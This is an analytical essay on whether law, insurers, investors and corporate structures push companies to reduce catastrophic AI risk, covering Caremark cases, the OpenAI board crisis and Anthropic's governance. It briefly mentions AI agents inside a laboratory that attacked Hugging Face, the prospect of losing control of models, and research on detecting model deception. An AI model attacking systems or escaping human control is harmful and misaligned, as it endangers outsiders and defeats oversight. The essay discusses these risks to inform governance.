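A very large buyer may also push for fewer restrictions. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic lost the contract, and NDTV reports that the Pentagon then banned the company. So a developer can withstand pressure from one of the world's most powerful customers, and whether public buyers make AI safer depends partly on what they want.

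Joint pressure would be more credible if customers agreed on written minimum requirements, had outside auditors check compliance, and were prepared to suspend use if a supplier fell short. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, so customers would need legal advice before threatening a boycott. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents developed with input from JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and others, already involves independent audits. Insurers could strengthen such standards by making compliance a condition of cover, as they did with multi-factor authentication for cyber insurance. A standard like this would mainly improve agents and how companies use them. It would affect a developer's training runs only if it covered them and the developer gave auditors access.

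Contract renewal is a customer's best opportunity to ask a model developer for safety terms. Palazzolo, in *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, reports hearing many accounts of large customers renegotiating their annual contracts with developers. Customers that ask only for a lower price miss this opportunity.

### Paying for research

Supporting university research, as Watkins and Weissbeck advise, could help with risks that a company's own controls don't address. A supermarket can't stop an AI laboratory from losing control of a model, but it can pay for research on detecting deception in models or identifying dangerous DNA orders. The effect is very uncertain, because most research projects don't lead to a safeguard that anybody uses, and a company may prefer to fund work that improves its own products.

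Companies that use AI can pay for research on the technology's worst risks, as Commonwealth Bank of Australia did by supporting the Delphi study. The bank's hands-off terms are a sensible model for other sponsors. The study has improved the evidence on what experts fear, but it did not test a safeguard. A power company could make a more distinctive contribution by giving researchers a realistic copy of its control system, on which they could test AI agents without endangering the grid.

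Companies could also help pay the independent evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that money is the problem, "as always", and asked who would pay for their work. If 100 companies that each spend $50 million a year on AI gave 1% of that to a common fund, evaluators would receive $50 million a year from outside the developers they examine. They would still need the developers' permission to test a model before its release, unless a law gave them access.

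## Do the law, insurers and investors give directors a reason to act?

The electricity company's directors decide whether to pay for drills, inspections and separate software. The law requires directors to watch for serious risks, insurers can charge careless companies more, and shareholders can vote against the board or sell their shares. These pressures are fairly strong when an accident would ruin the company, but much weaker when most of the harm would fall on other people.

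### The duty of oversight

About two thirds of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely define what American directors must do. In 1996 the state's Court of Chancery considered a settlement with the directors of Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over alleged illegal payments to doctors. The court said directors must make a good-faith effort to learn about serious risks inside their company. Lawyers call a lawsuit over this duty of oversight a Caremark claim.

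Directors breach the duty if they set up no system for reporting such risks to the board, or if they have one but consciously ignore the reports it produces, for example by doing nothing about clear evidence of illegal conduct. In both cases they must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job, so even gross carelessness is not enough.

Caremark cases are hard for shareholders to win, but a director who loses one may have to pay damages personally. Most Delaware companies have a charter clause that protects directors from paying damages for carelessness. The clause can't protect them from claims of disloyalty, as The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains. Since 2006, the Delaware Supreme Court has treated a knowing failure of oversight as disloyalty.

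Very few directors lose Caremark cases. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) recalls that William Allen, the judge who decided the original case, called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, but the board normally decides whether the company sues. Shareholders must therefore show at the outset, with specific facts, that the board can't judge the matter impartially, usually because most of its members would probably be liable themselves. In July 2025, an $8 billion claim by Meta's shareholders went to trial, perhaps the first Caremark claim against a public company's director to do so, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled on the second day.

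### Marchand, SolarWinds and Boeing

In 2015 the ice cream maker Blue Bell suffered a listeria outbreak that investigators linked to three deaths. It recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workforce. Its board had no food safety committee, as Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) notes. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim go ahead. It reasoned that food safety is "mission critical" for a company that sells only food, so the board has to oversee it and can't leave it to managers.

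Two years later the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed and killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The victims' families had to bring their own claims against the company. Boeing also agreed to set up a safety committee and to appoint directors who knew about aviation or engineering.

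In January 2024 a door plug blew off another Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again. Judge Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026 (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders filled 95 pages with reports that they called red flags, but Zurn ruled that general news about defects and inexperienced staff doesn't qualify. A red flag must show directors that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious trouble, and it must concern the kind of failure that then happens.

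Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) calls the ruling a practical roadmap for boards and advises them to assign each critical risk to someone, follow up on reports and keep good minutes. Boeing's directors did these things, and Boeing still delivered a badly made aircraft. A court can check that a board has a committee and reads its reports, but it won't check whether the company spent enough on safety.

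The closest precedent for AI is the case of the software company SolarWinds. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in its software and used it to enter the systems of up to 18,000 customers, which shows how one company's weak security can endanger others. According to *Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk* (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, 2022), shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity once in the two years before the attack and that the company had used the password "solarwinds123".

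The court dismissed the claim anyway. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, the directors didn't know about the password, and SolarWinds had broken no law on how to protect its systems. The judge reasoned that without such a law, how much a company spends to keep criminals out is a business decision. He left open whether directors could ever be liable for failing to monitor a purely commercial risk. According to Skadden's *Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Because of Reporting Systems* (2022), he thought they might be liable in an "extreme hypothetical".

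### Does the duty cover AI?

No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about the oversight of AI by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Law professor Pierluigi Matera expects the standard to stay the same. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he argues that AI mainly changes how directors prove their good faith. Many companies now use AI to sort compliance alerts and employees' complaints. If the software misses a problem, the board receives no warning that it could consciously ignore. But if a regulator then finds violations that the software failed to report, the directors have learned that their monitoring doesn't work, and they would risk liability if they kept relying on it.

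Rules on AI are patchy, so *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, from the law firm Akin, warns that boards can't point to a basic level of compliance that would make them safe. This is sensible advice for a cautious client, but the SolarWinds case suggests that patchy rules also protect directors. Shareholders find it very hard to prove bad faith if there was no law for the board to ignore.

The duty of oversight therefore gives directors the strongest reason to act where another law already applies. American grid operators, for example, are legally required to follow cybersecurity standards. If an electricity company's directors knew that its AI agents were breaching those standards and did nothing, they would face a real risk of liability. Directors of frontier AI developers have had a similar reason to be careful since California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their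 own published safety frameworks. But a retailer that gives an AI agent too much access may not break any rule, in which case the duty gives its directors less reason to act.

Many boards don't yet give AI regular attention. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* (Maciejko and colleagues, CLS Blue Sky Blog) cites surveys in which 26% of boards discussed AI at every meeting and 27% had formally added it to a committee's responsibilities. Yet 83% of large listed companies told investors in 2025 that AI was a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. The advice boards receive is mostly about risks to their own company. A typical checklist for directors, republished by Mondaq, covers the cost of AI, dependence on one supplier, competitors who adopt it faster, and fines, but not the harm the company's systems could do to people who have never dealt with the company.

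### Harm to people outside the company

Directors owe the duty of oversight to the company. Somebody whose relative dies in a blackout can sue the electricity company for negligence, but can't bring a Caremark claim against its directors. Directors who knowingly let the company impose a lawful risk on outsiders might not be breaching the duty.

Suppose engineers tell the electricity company's board that its AI agents add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a regional disaster. No rule forbids the agents, and a safeguard would cost $100 million. If the directors discuss the report, record their reasons and decline to pay, they have probably met their duty. A disaster would also seriously harm the company, so shareholders could argue that the report was a red flag. But under Zurn's ruling, the need to act must be so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. A 0.1% probability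 probably wouldn't meet that test, especially if the board had discussed it.

British law explicitly requires directors to consider outsiders. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, directors must promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders. In doing so they must "have regard" to the long-term consequences of their decisions, to employees, suppliers and customers, and to the effect on the community and the environment. Large companies must also explain each year how their directors did this. A British board would therefore find it harder to omit a regional blackout from its discussion.

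The board could still discuss the blackout and decide not to pay for the safeguard. British directors owe this duty to the company, and only the company, or shareholders with a court's permission, can enforce it. In 2023 the environmental group ClientEarth, which owned 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court for permission to sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy. The court refused, largely because directors have to weigh such matters themselves.

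The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and sets no rules for boards, but Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that it creates expectations of oversight, traceable decisions and advance risk assessment. Those expectations could make courts less willing to defer to a board that did none of these things.

### Why limited liability weakens the incentive

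Directors have a financial reason to avoid a disaster their company would have to pay for. But limited liability means that shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, even if the company can't pay all its debts. When the possible harm exceeds the company's value, this creates a very large externality, which is a cost that falls on people outside the company.

Suppose a company worth $20 billion uses AI in a way that has a 0.1% chance of causing a $500 billion loss. The expected loss to society is 0.1% of $500 billion, or $500 million. The shareholders can lose at most $20 billion, so their expected loss is at most $20 million. Now suppose a $100 million precaution would halve the chance of the disaster.

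| | Society as a whole | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $500 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $250 million | $10 million |
| Saving | $250 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $100 million | $100 million |
| Net result | $150 million gain | $90 million loss |

The precaution would be worth the money for society if the chance of disaster without it were above 0.04%, but for shareholders only if that chance were above 1%. Between these two figures, a board that served its shareholders perfectly would turn it down.

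The problem gets worse as the possible harm grows. If the loss were $10 billion, the company could pay for all of it, and a court that made it do so would give shareholders the right incentive. If the loss were $500 billion, shareholders would bear at most a twenty-fifth of it, and probably less, because victims may be unable to prove who caused the harm. Directors may be more careful than shareholders' losses alone would make them, because their own jobs, reputations and safety are also at risk.

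Some frontier developers are now worth enough on paper to cover a $500 billion loss. In November 2026 Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its initial public offering, according to a Financial Times headline listed by CLS Blue Sky Blog. But most of that value reflects profits that investors expect in the future. If the company's model caused a disaster, much of the value would disappear before any victim could claim it.

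### Making companies pay for more of the harm

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware who wrote the Marchand opinion, wants the law to hold companies liable for more of the damage their AI causes. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) proposes starting with strict liability, so that victims would not have to prove that the company was careless. A company could not defend itself by saying that it didn't understand how its AI worked. In time, courts might allow a defence for companies that can show their AI is safer than human decision-making alone.

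He also wants to stop companies from putting risky AI into a subsidiary with few assets. Courts would follow the chain of ownership up until they found a company with enough money and human managers. If even the company at the top could not pay, its individual investors would be liable. This last step would end limited liability for harm from AI and so close the gap in the example. But collecting $480 billion from pension funds and small savers would be nearly impossible, and the prospect of liability might drive investors away from useful AI as well as dangerous AI. His other proposals would work much better for harms that a large company could pay for.

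Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a careless company causes a smaller accident, a court would add punitive damages (money beyond the victims' losses) to reflect the much worse outcome it had risked. In the example, $480 million of the expected loss falls on outsiders. If the same carelessness also had a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident, the court could award $4.8 billion in punitive damages after that accident, because 10% of $4.8 billion is $480 million. The company could pay this and survive. A precaution that halved both risks would then save shareholders about $250 million, as much as it would save society, so they would want the board to buy it.

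The arithmetic works at any scale, which is rare among these proposals. But a court would have to estimate the chance of something that had never happened, and experts disagree about such chances by a factor of a hundred or more. The award would also be 96 times the victims' losses, and the US Supreme Court has said that awards of ten times the losses or more will rarely be constitutional. Finally, the method needs a smaller accident to come first, so it would do nothing about a danger whose first sign was the catastrophe.

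### What insurers are doing

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect customers, demand precautions and charge less to those who take them. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends this approach and criticises the alternative of no longer covering AI.

Many insurers have started to exclude AI risks. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to do so in corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording most insurers use, released optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures somebody or damages property. Verisk's definition of generative AI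 includes systems that create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, so it would cover the model behind almost any current AI agent.

Companies still have some cover. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may pay for losses when an AI failure interrupts business, and that insurers can choose not to use an available exclusion. But Fenwick, another law firm, sees insurers generally moving away from policies that didn't mention AI and therefore often covered it.

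These exclusions leave a company to pay for an accident itself, so its shareholders gain more from preventing it. But the company also loses an insurer that would have checked its precautions, and its victims lose a source of compensation. For a moderate accident, either the stronger incentive or the lost checks could matter more. For a $500 billion disaster, the exclusions make almost no difference, because the old policies would have paid only a tiny part of the loss.

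WR Berkley's "absolute" exclusion may matter more to directors personally, because the insurer wrote it for policies that include directors' liability insurance. In the first Boeing case, insurers paid the settlement. Delaware law generally doesn't allow a company to reimburse its directors for a settlement of that kind, so without insurance they would have to pay it themselves. A director who finds this exclusion in the company's policy has a good reason to ask what the company's AI agents can do. That incentive stops growing once the possible claim exceeds the director's wealth, and the exclusion doesn't make a Caremark claim easier to win.

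Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI mistakes. Such policies can encourage better testing, because insurers will learn from frequent small claims which precautions work, but they can't learn this way which precautions would prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. Insurers also need most customers not to claim at the same time, and a fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of them on one day.

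The financial pressure is weak at this scale too. Suppose the company in the example bought $1 billion of cover, which would be a very large policy. Halving the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.05% would reduce the insurer's expected payment by $500,000. The insurer could cut the price by at most about that much, which wouldn't persuade anyone to spend $100 million.

Some legal scholars, including Weil, would make insurance compulsory for developers of dangerous systems, as it already is for nuclear power. Each American nuclear site must carry $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every owner contributes roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Sharing the cost gives every owner a reason to care about safety at the others' reactors, but the total would cover only about 3% of a $500 billion loss. American law also caps the nuclear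 industry's liability at roughly $16 billion and leaves Congress to decide what to do about the rest. A compulsory scheme for AI could compensate the victims of a large accident and force developers to let insurers look at their work, but it could not make developers bear the cost of an extreme accident.

### Investors who own the whole market

Limited liability protects shareholders from a company's debts, but not from losses on their other investments. An index fund owns part of almost every listed company, so if one of them causes a disaster, the fund also loses money on the airlines, banks and shops that suffer from it. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, argued in 2020 that such investors have a financial reason to make oil companies reduce their emissions. By the same argument, they have a financial reason to make AI companies reduce the risk of a disaster.

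A fund that owns 5% of every listed company, including the one in the example, would pay $5 million of the $100 million precaution. The precaution reduces society's expected loss by $250 million. If 60% of that loss would have fallen on listed companies, the fund's share of the expected saving is 5% of $150 million, or $7.5 million. The fund would gain $2.5 million overall, although a shareholder who owned only this company would lose. The fund would break even if listed companies' share of the loss were 40%.

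In theory this works best for extreme risks, since no investor can diversify away from a disaster that damages the whole economy. But share prices would not reflect much of the harm, such as a family's loss when someone dies. The fund's managers also gain very little. At a fee of 0.05% a year, the extra $2.5 million would earn them $1,250 annually, far less than it would cost to investigate one company's AI.

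Strine thinks large investors push in the opposite direction. The people whose savings they manage also pay taxes, breathe the air and need jobs, so they suffer when companies pass costs on to society. But fund managers are under pressure to deliver short-term profits, and they pass this pressure on to the companies that develop and use AI.

Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, proposed that Apple and Netflix report on how they use AI and what ethical guidelines they follow. The proposals won 37.5% of the votes at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix. This is strong support for proposals that management opposes, and it shows that many investors want more information. But the proposals dealt mainly with workers and creative rights, so the votes are weak evidence of how much investors would pay to reduce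 the risk of a catastrophe.

Such votes are normally advisory, so a board can ignore them even if they pass. At Meta and Alphabet, they can't pass without the support of the founders, who hold a majority of the voting power. Some developers also have unusual governance structures that limit what ordinary shareholders can do.

It has been getting harder for shareholders to put proposals to a vote. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, said it would stop reviewing most companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot, which made it easier for companies to exclude them. A year later, Delaware was preparing for the looming end of the rule that gives shareholders the right to submit proposals, according to a headline listed by CLS Blue Sky Blog. An investor who sells in protest has even less influence, because the buyer may care less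 about the risk.

### What boards can do, and why Strine still wants outside rules

Strine has spent much of his career judging and advising boards, and he thinks they can do far more about AI than most do now. He wants directors first to understand how their company uses AI to make money, and to see the system at work from the point of view of the employees who operate it and the customers it affects. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, respectable directors approved financial protection that depended on the company's own share price and would fail exactly when Enron needed it. Strine believes they would have noticed the flaw if they had asked somebody to explain in plain language how the protection worked.

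He would also have a specialised committee oversee the main risks of a company's business. Many boards leave them to the audit committee, which is already busy with the accounts and whose members are mostly financial experts. At the electricity company, a committee on grid safety could ask how long the last manual drill took and which agents can reach important equipment. Directors who can't or won't learn about AI should give up their seats. Pay matters too, because employees who earn bonuses only for sales will not believe speeches about safety. Boards should also make it easy for employees to raise concerns, because employees often see a problem first.

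A board that did all this would be much more likely to discover the $100 million precaution. It would then have to explain to shareholders why they should lose $90 million to benefit strangers. Delaware's courts give directors wide discretion, so the board could probably defend the decision as good for the company's reputation and long-term future. But the duty of oversight wouldn't require it to spend the money, and investors could replace directors who made such decisions too often.

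Strine bases his case for outside rules on what companies did with earlier technologies. They sold tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol for profit while other people bore much of the harm. Shareholders often got back more than they had invested, even when the company never fully compensated its victims. He compares business to a football match with a bad referee, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half. Careful companies need enforceable rules so that they don't lose business to careless ones.

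Strine doubts that companies will leave those rules alone. American companies can spend their shareholders' money on politics, and he says technology companies, like others, use it to get weaker regulation. He would require a large majority of shareholders to approve any political spending, and ban company donations to partisan committees. Watkins and Weissbeck want business leaders to help governments write AI policy, but propose no such limits on how companies use that influence.

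## Can a company that builds frontier AI restrain itself?

Most directors can satisfy the law without spending much to prevent harm to outsiders. This matters more at a frontier developer, because its leaders decide how capable the next model will be and whether to release it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic warned early on that advanced AI could be dangerous, and they gave their companies unusual structures to keep profit from taking priority over safety. Events since 2023 have tested both these structures and the developers' written promises.

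### What researchers asked developers to do

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. The money would pay for work such as finding out how models reach their answers, testing them for dangerous capabilities, and building defences against misuse.

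OpenAI's figure for alignment, a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power, suggests that the company was still well below a third in October 2026. The comparison is inexact because the researchers had in mind a third of the whole research budget, not only computing power, and meant it to cover more than alignment.

Bengio and colleagues also wanted "if-then" commitments, in which a developer says in advance what it will do if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability. They wanted the commitments to be detailed and independent experts to scrutinise them. They saw the commitments as a stopgap until governments finished writing regulations.

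In the longer run they wanted developers to make a safety case before taking a risky step. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a plan keeps the risk within acceptable limits. Aircraft makers already have to produce them. The developer can't proceed until it has shown that the risk is within limits the government sets, whereas an if-then commitment normally lets it carry on until a test reveals a danger.

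### How a safety framework works

Developers put their if-then commitments into safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A framework specifies a threshold for a dangerous capability, a test for whether a model has reached it, the safeguards the developer must then have, and a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead.

Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One of its thresholds was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Its tests did not show that Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out. Anthropic therefore applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution before releasing the model. These included software that blocks dangerous answers and tighter protection against theft of the model.

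Testing is the weakest technical step. Bengio and colleagues warn that a test can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably show that a model lacks one, since the model may do better in a slightly different setting or after further training. They recommend large safety margins. For example, if a developer thinks a model would be dangerous once it could complete half of a set of weapons-related tasks, the developer might require safeguards once a model completes a fifth of them.

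The decision is politically the weakest step because the company that wrote the threshold usually also runs the test, judges the safeguards and profits from the release. It can change the threshold if it doesn't like the result. A framework that applies mainly to releases also does little to control models running inside the laboratory, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

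OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donations could not pay for the computing power it needed, so it later set up a company that could sell shares to investors. The nonprofit's directors kept full control. Their duty was to ensure that advanced AI was safe and benefited all of humanity, not to make money for investors such as Microsoft, which held 49% of the company.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, reconstruct the episode from press reports. They think the directors acted at least partly because Altman seemed to be bringing products to market too quickly and without telling them enough. He had also clashed with one director, Helen Toner, over a research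 paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Personal conflicts may also have contributed.

Microsoft heard about the dismissal moments before it happened, and soon joined other investors in pressing for Altman's return. Jason Kwon told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. On 19 November the board appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and some of his colleagues.

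The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the directors who had removed Altman, also signed. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept his seat.

The directors had the legal power to replace the chief executive, but they couldn't make the staff stay or make Microsoft side with them. Without the staff or Microsoft's support, the company they controlled would no longer have been able to do much.

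### Tallarita's five lessons

Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who doubts that corporate governance can contain catastrophic risk, wrote in the Harvard Business Review about five lessons from the crisis. Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, summarised them in December 2023.

1. A company that is serious about a social purpose can't rely on traditional corporate governance. It has to limit the power of its executives as well as its investors.
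2. Even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. Tallarita thought a watertight design might be possible, but he knew of nobody who had produced one.
3. Independent directors are not enough. A director with no money at stake has no financial reason to favour investors, but also none to work hard for the mission. Outside scrutiny of the board's decisions might help, as might incentives tied to the social goal.
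4. Companies should try to make safety profitable. Tallarita considered this the best hope for private governance of AI safety, if such governance is possible at all.
5. Boards need "cognitive distance", meaning directors who see the risks differently from the people who develop AI. He thought the old board, with its many AI experts, might have had too little of it. The new board had more conventional businesspeople and might have the same problem.

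Tallarita warns more broadly about disasters that nobody can reverse. Once people have lost control of an AI system, a board that cares about safety can no longer "pull the plug". He points out that the law deals with nuclear proliferation and biological hazards through extraordinary controls, and he thinks AI needs the same. Good corporate governance can help during a transition, but in his view it can't replace government in the long term.

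The OpenAI crisis is only one case, and the board handled it badly. It explained little, surprised its most important partner and had no permanent successor ready. Better-prepared directors might have won, so the crisis doesn't prove that every governance structure would fail. Tallarita's argument about irreversible disasters is stronger because it doesn't depend on how one board behaved.

His fourth lesson probably applies best to dangers that customers can see. A developer loses business if its agents delete customers' files, so it has a commercial reason to prevent that. It has much less commercial reason to prevent a pandemic, because most of the victims would not be its customers.

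### Amoral drift

Tallarita borrowed the idea behind his second lesson from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In 2017 they used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to give up social commitments under market pressure, even when many shareholders would prefer to keep them.

Suppose a bidder who plans to raise profits by polluting offers $110 a share for a clean company whose shares trade at $100. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She would pay $10,000 to prevent the pollution, but there is only a one in 100,000 chance that her shares will decide the outcome. Refusing the offer is therefore worth about ten cents to her, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder wins. A board that foresees this may start polluting first, to raise the share price and keep bidders away.

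OpenAI and Anthropic did not have large numbers of small shareholders when they designed their corporate structures. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, therefore attributes the pressure for profit to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own large stakes in the company's future profits. Like shareholders, they want the company to make money, but they can also cripple it by leaving.

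OpenAI's employees had a lot to lose in November 2023. Investors were backing out of a planned purchase of employees' shares, and some considered valuing the company at zero. When the sale went through three months later, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its value a year earlier. Microsoft had similar leverage as a supplier. Altman once said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI. On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against shareholders, although employees and large technology companies were the greater threat.

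The chapter presents this explanation as partly speculation. Employees may also have trusted Altman, or resented his dismissal because nobody had properly explained it to them. Employees don't always push for profit. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that developers were racing to build systems they might not be able to control.

A company could also try to restrain itself by changing how it pays people, for example by giving employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if accidents happened. But safety is hard to measure, and whoever measured it would have great influence over pay. Awards like these also typically depend on about three years' results, while some dangers may take much longer to appear.

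A company could also borrow money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. Scholars have proposed one type of bond that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals, and another that turns into shares if the founders abandon those goals. Investors in either would have to accept lower returns for the sake of safety, and there may be too few of them to finance a company that needs many billions of dollars.

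### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic now

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit. Under the structure they accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and appoints all of its directors. Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors and employees own the rest. Investors' profits are no longer capped.

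OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people affected by the company, and a stated public benefit. On safety and security, however, OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the business's board. The attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation neglects its mission, but Tallarita notes that such officials are usually too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly. Fried and Reiter note that all but one of the Foundation's directors in May 2026 also sat on the business's board,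 so the two boards could hardly check each other.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which an American company needs before it can sell shares to the public. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but can't directly dismiss the chief executive. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Public shareholders will together have 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

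The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes how Anthropic will fill its seven board seats. The trust elects three directors by itself, and shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, will sit on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the founders and the trust disagreed about the seventh director, the other six could split evenly.

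| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian of the mission | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Guardian's share of the business | 26% | None |
| Power over the board | Appoints every director | Elects three of seven and nominates a fourth |
| When safety conflicts with profit | Directors may consider only the mission | Directors weigh mission, profit and other interests |
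| Power over releases | Safety committee can halt them | Acts through the directors it elects |
| Outside check on the guardian | Two attorneys general | Founders and employees together can overrule it |

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay. Once too few remain, he thinks the trust would take over, but he sees it as a body for good governance in general, without a particular focus on AI safety.

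It is also unclear who would act if the trustees were too lenient. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company and some long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money but would have little reason to sue trustees who let the company do something profitable and unsafe.

### When guardians do too much

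Most critics expect such guardians to give in to investors. Fried and Reiter, of Harvard, think the guardians could also do too much, harming both their own mission and investors. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts, divestment by American states and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. This backlash led Unilever to override the directors in 2022 and give the Israeli company everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream permanently, which the directors had been trying to prevent.

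Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed the company, Altman stayed, and some of the researchers who reportedly cared most about safety later left to start competing businesses. Fried and Reiter therefore see a reason for Anthropic's "kill switch", which, before the share offering, let a large majority of shareholders end the trust's power. Trustees who know that investors can remove them are less likely to act rashly but, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, they are also less likely to stop a dangerous and very profitable model.

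Two failures are weak evidence about a whole type of organisation, and one of them had nothing to do with AI. The researchers might also have left OpenAI without the directors' action. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes, though the paper doesn't specify which.

Preventing a catastrophe could justify a large financial loss, so harm to investors matters less here than it does to Fried and Reiter. Their point that restraint can backfire is more important. If a director stops a project, its engineers may continue it at a rival with fewer safeguards. Fried and Reiter expect this risk to deter OpenAI's current directors from holding back its research.

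### Promises that became weaker

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Outsiders may therefore learn more about Anthropic's safety work, but they can no longer count on the company to pause when its safeguards are inadequate.

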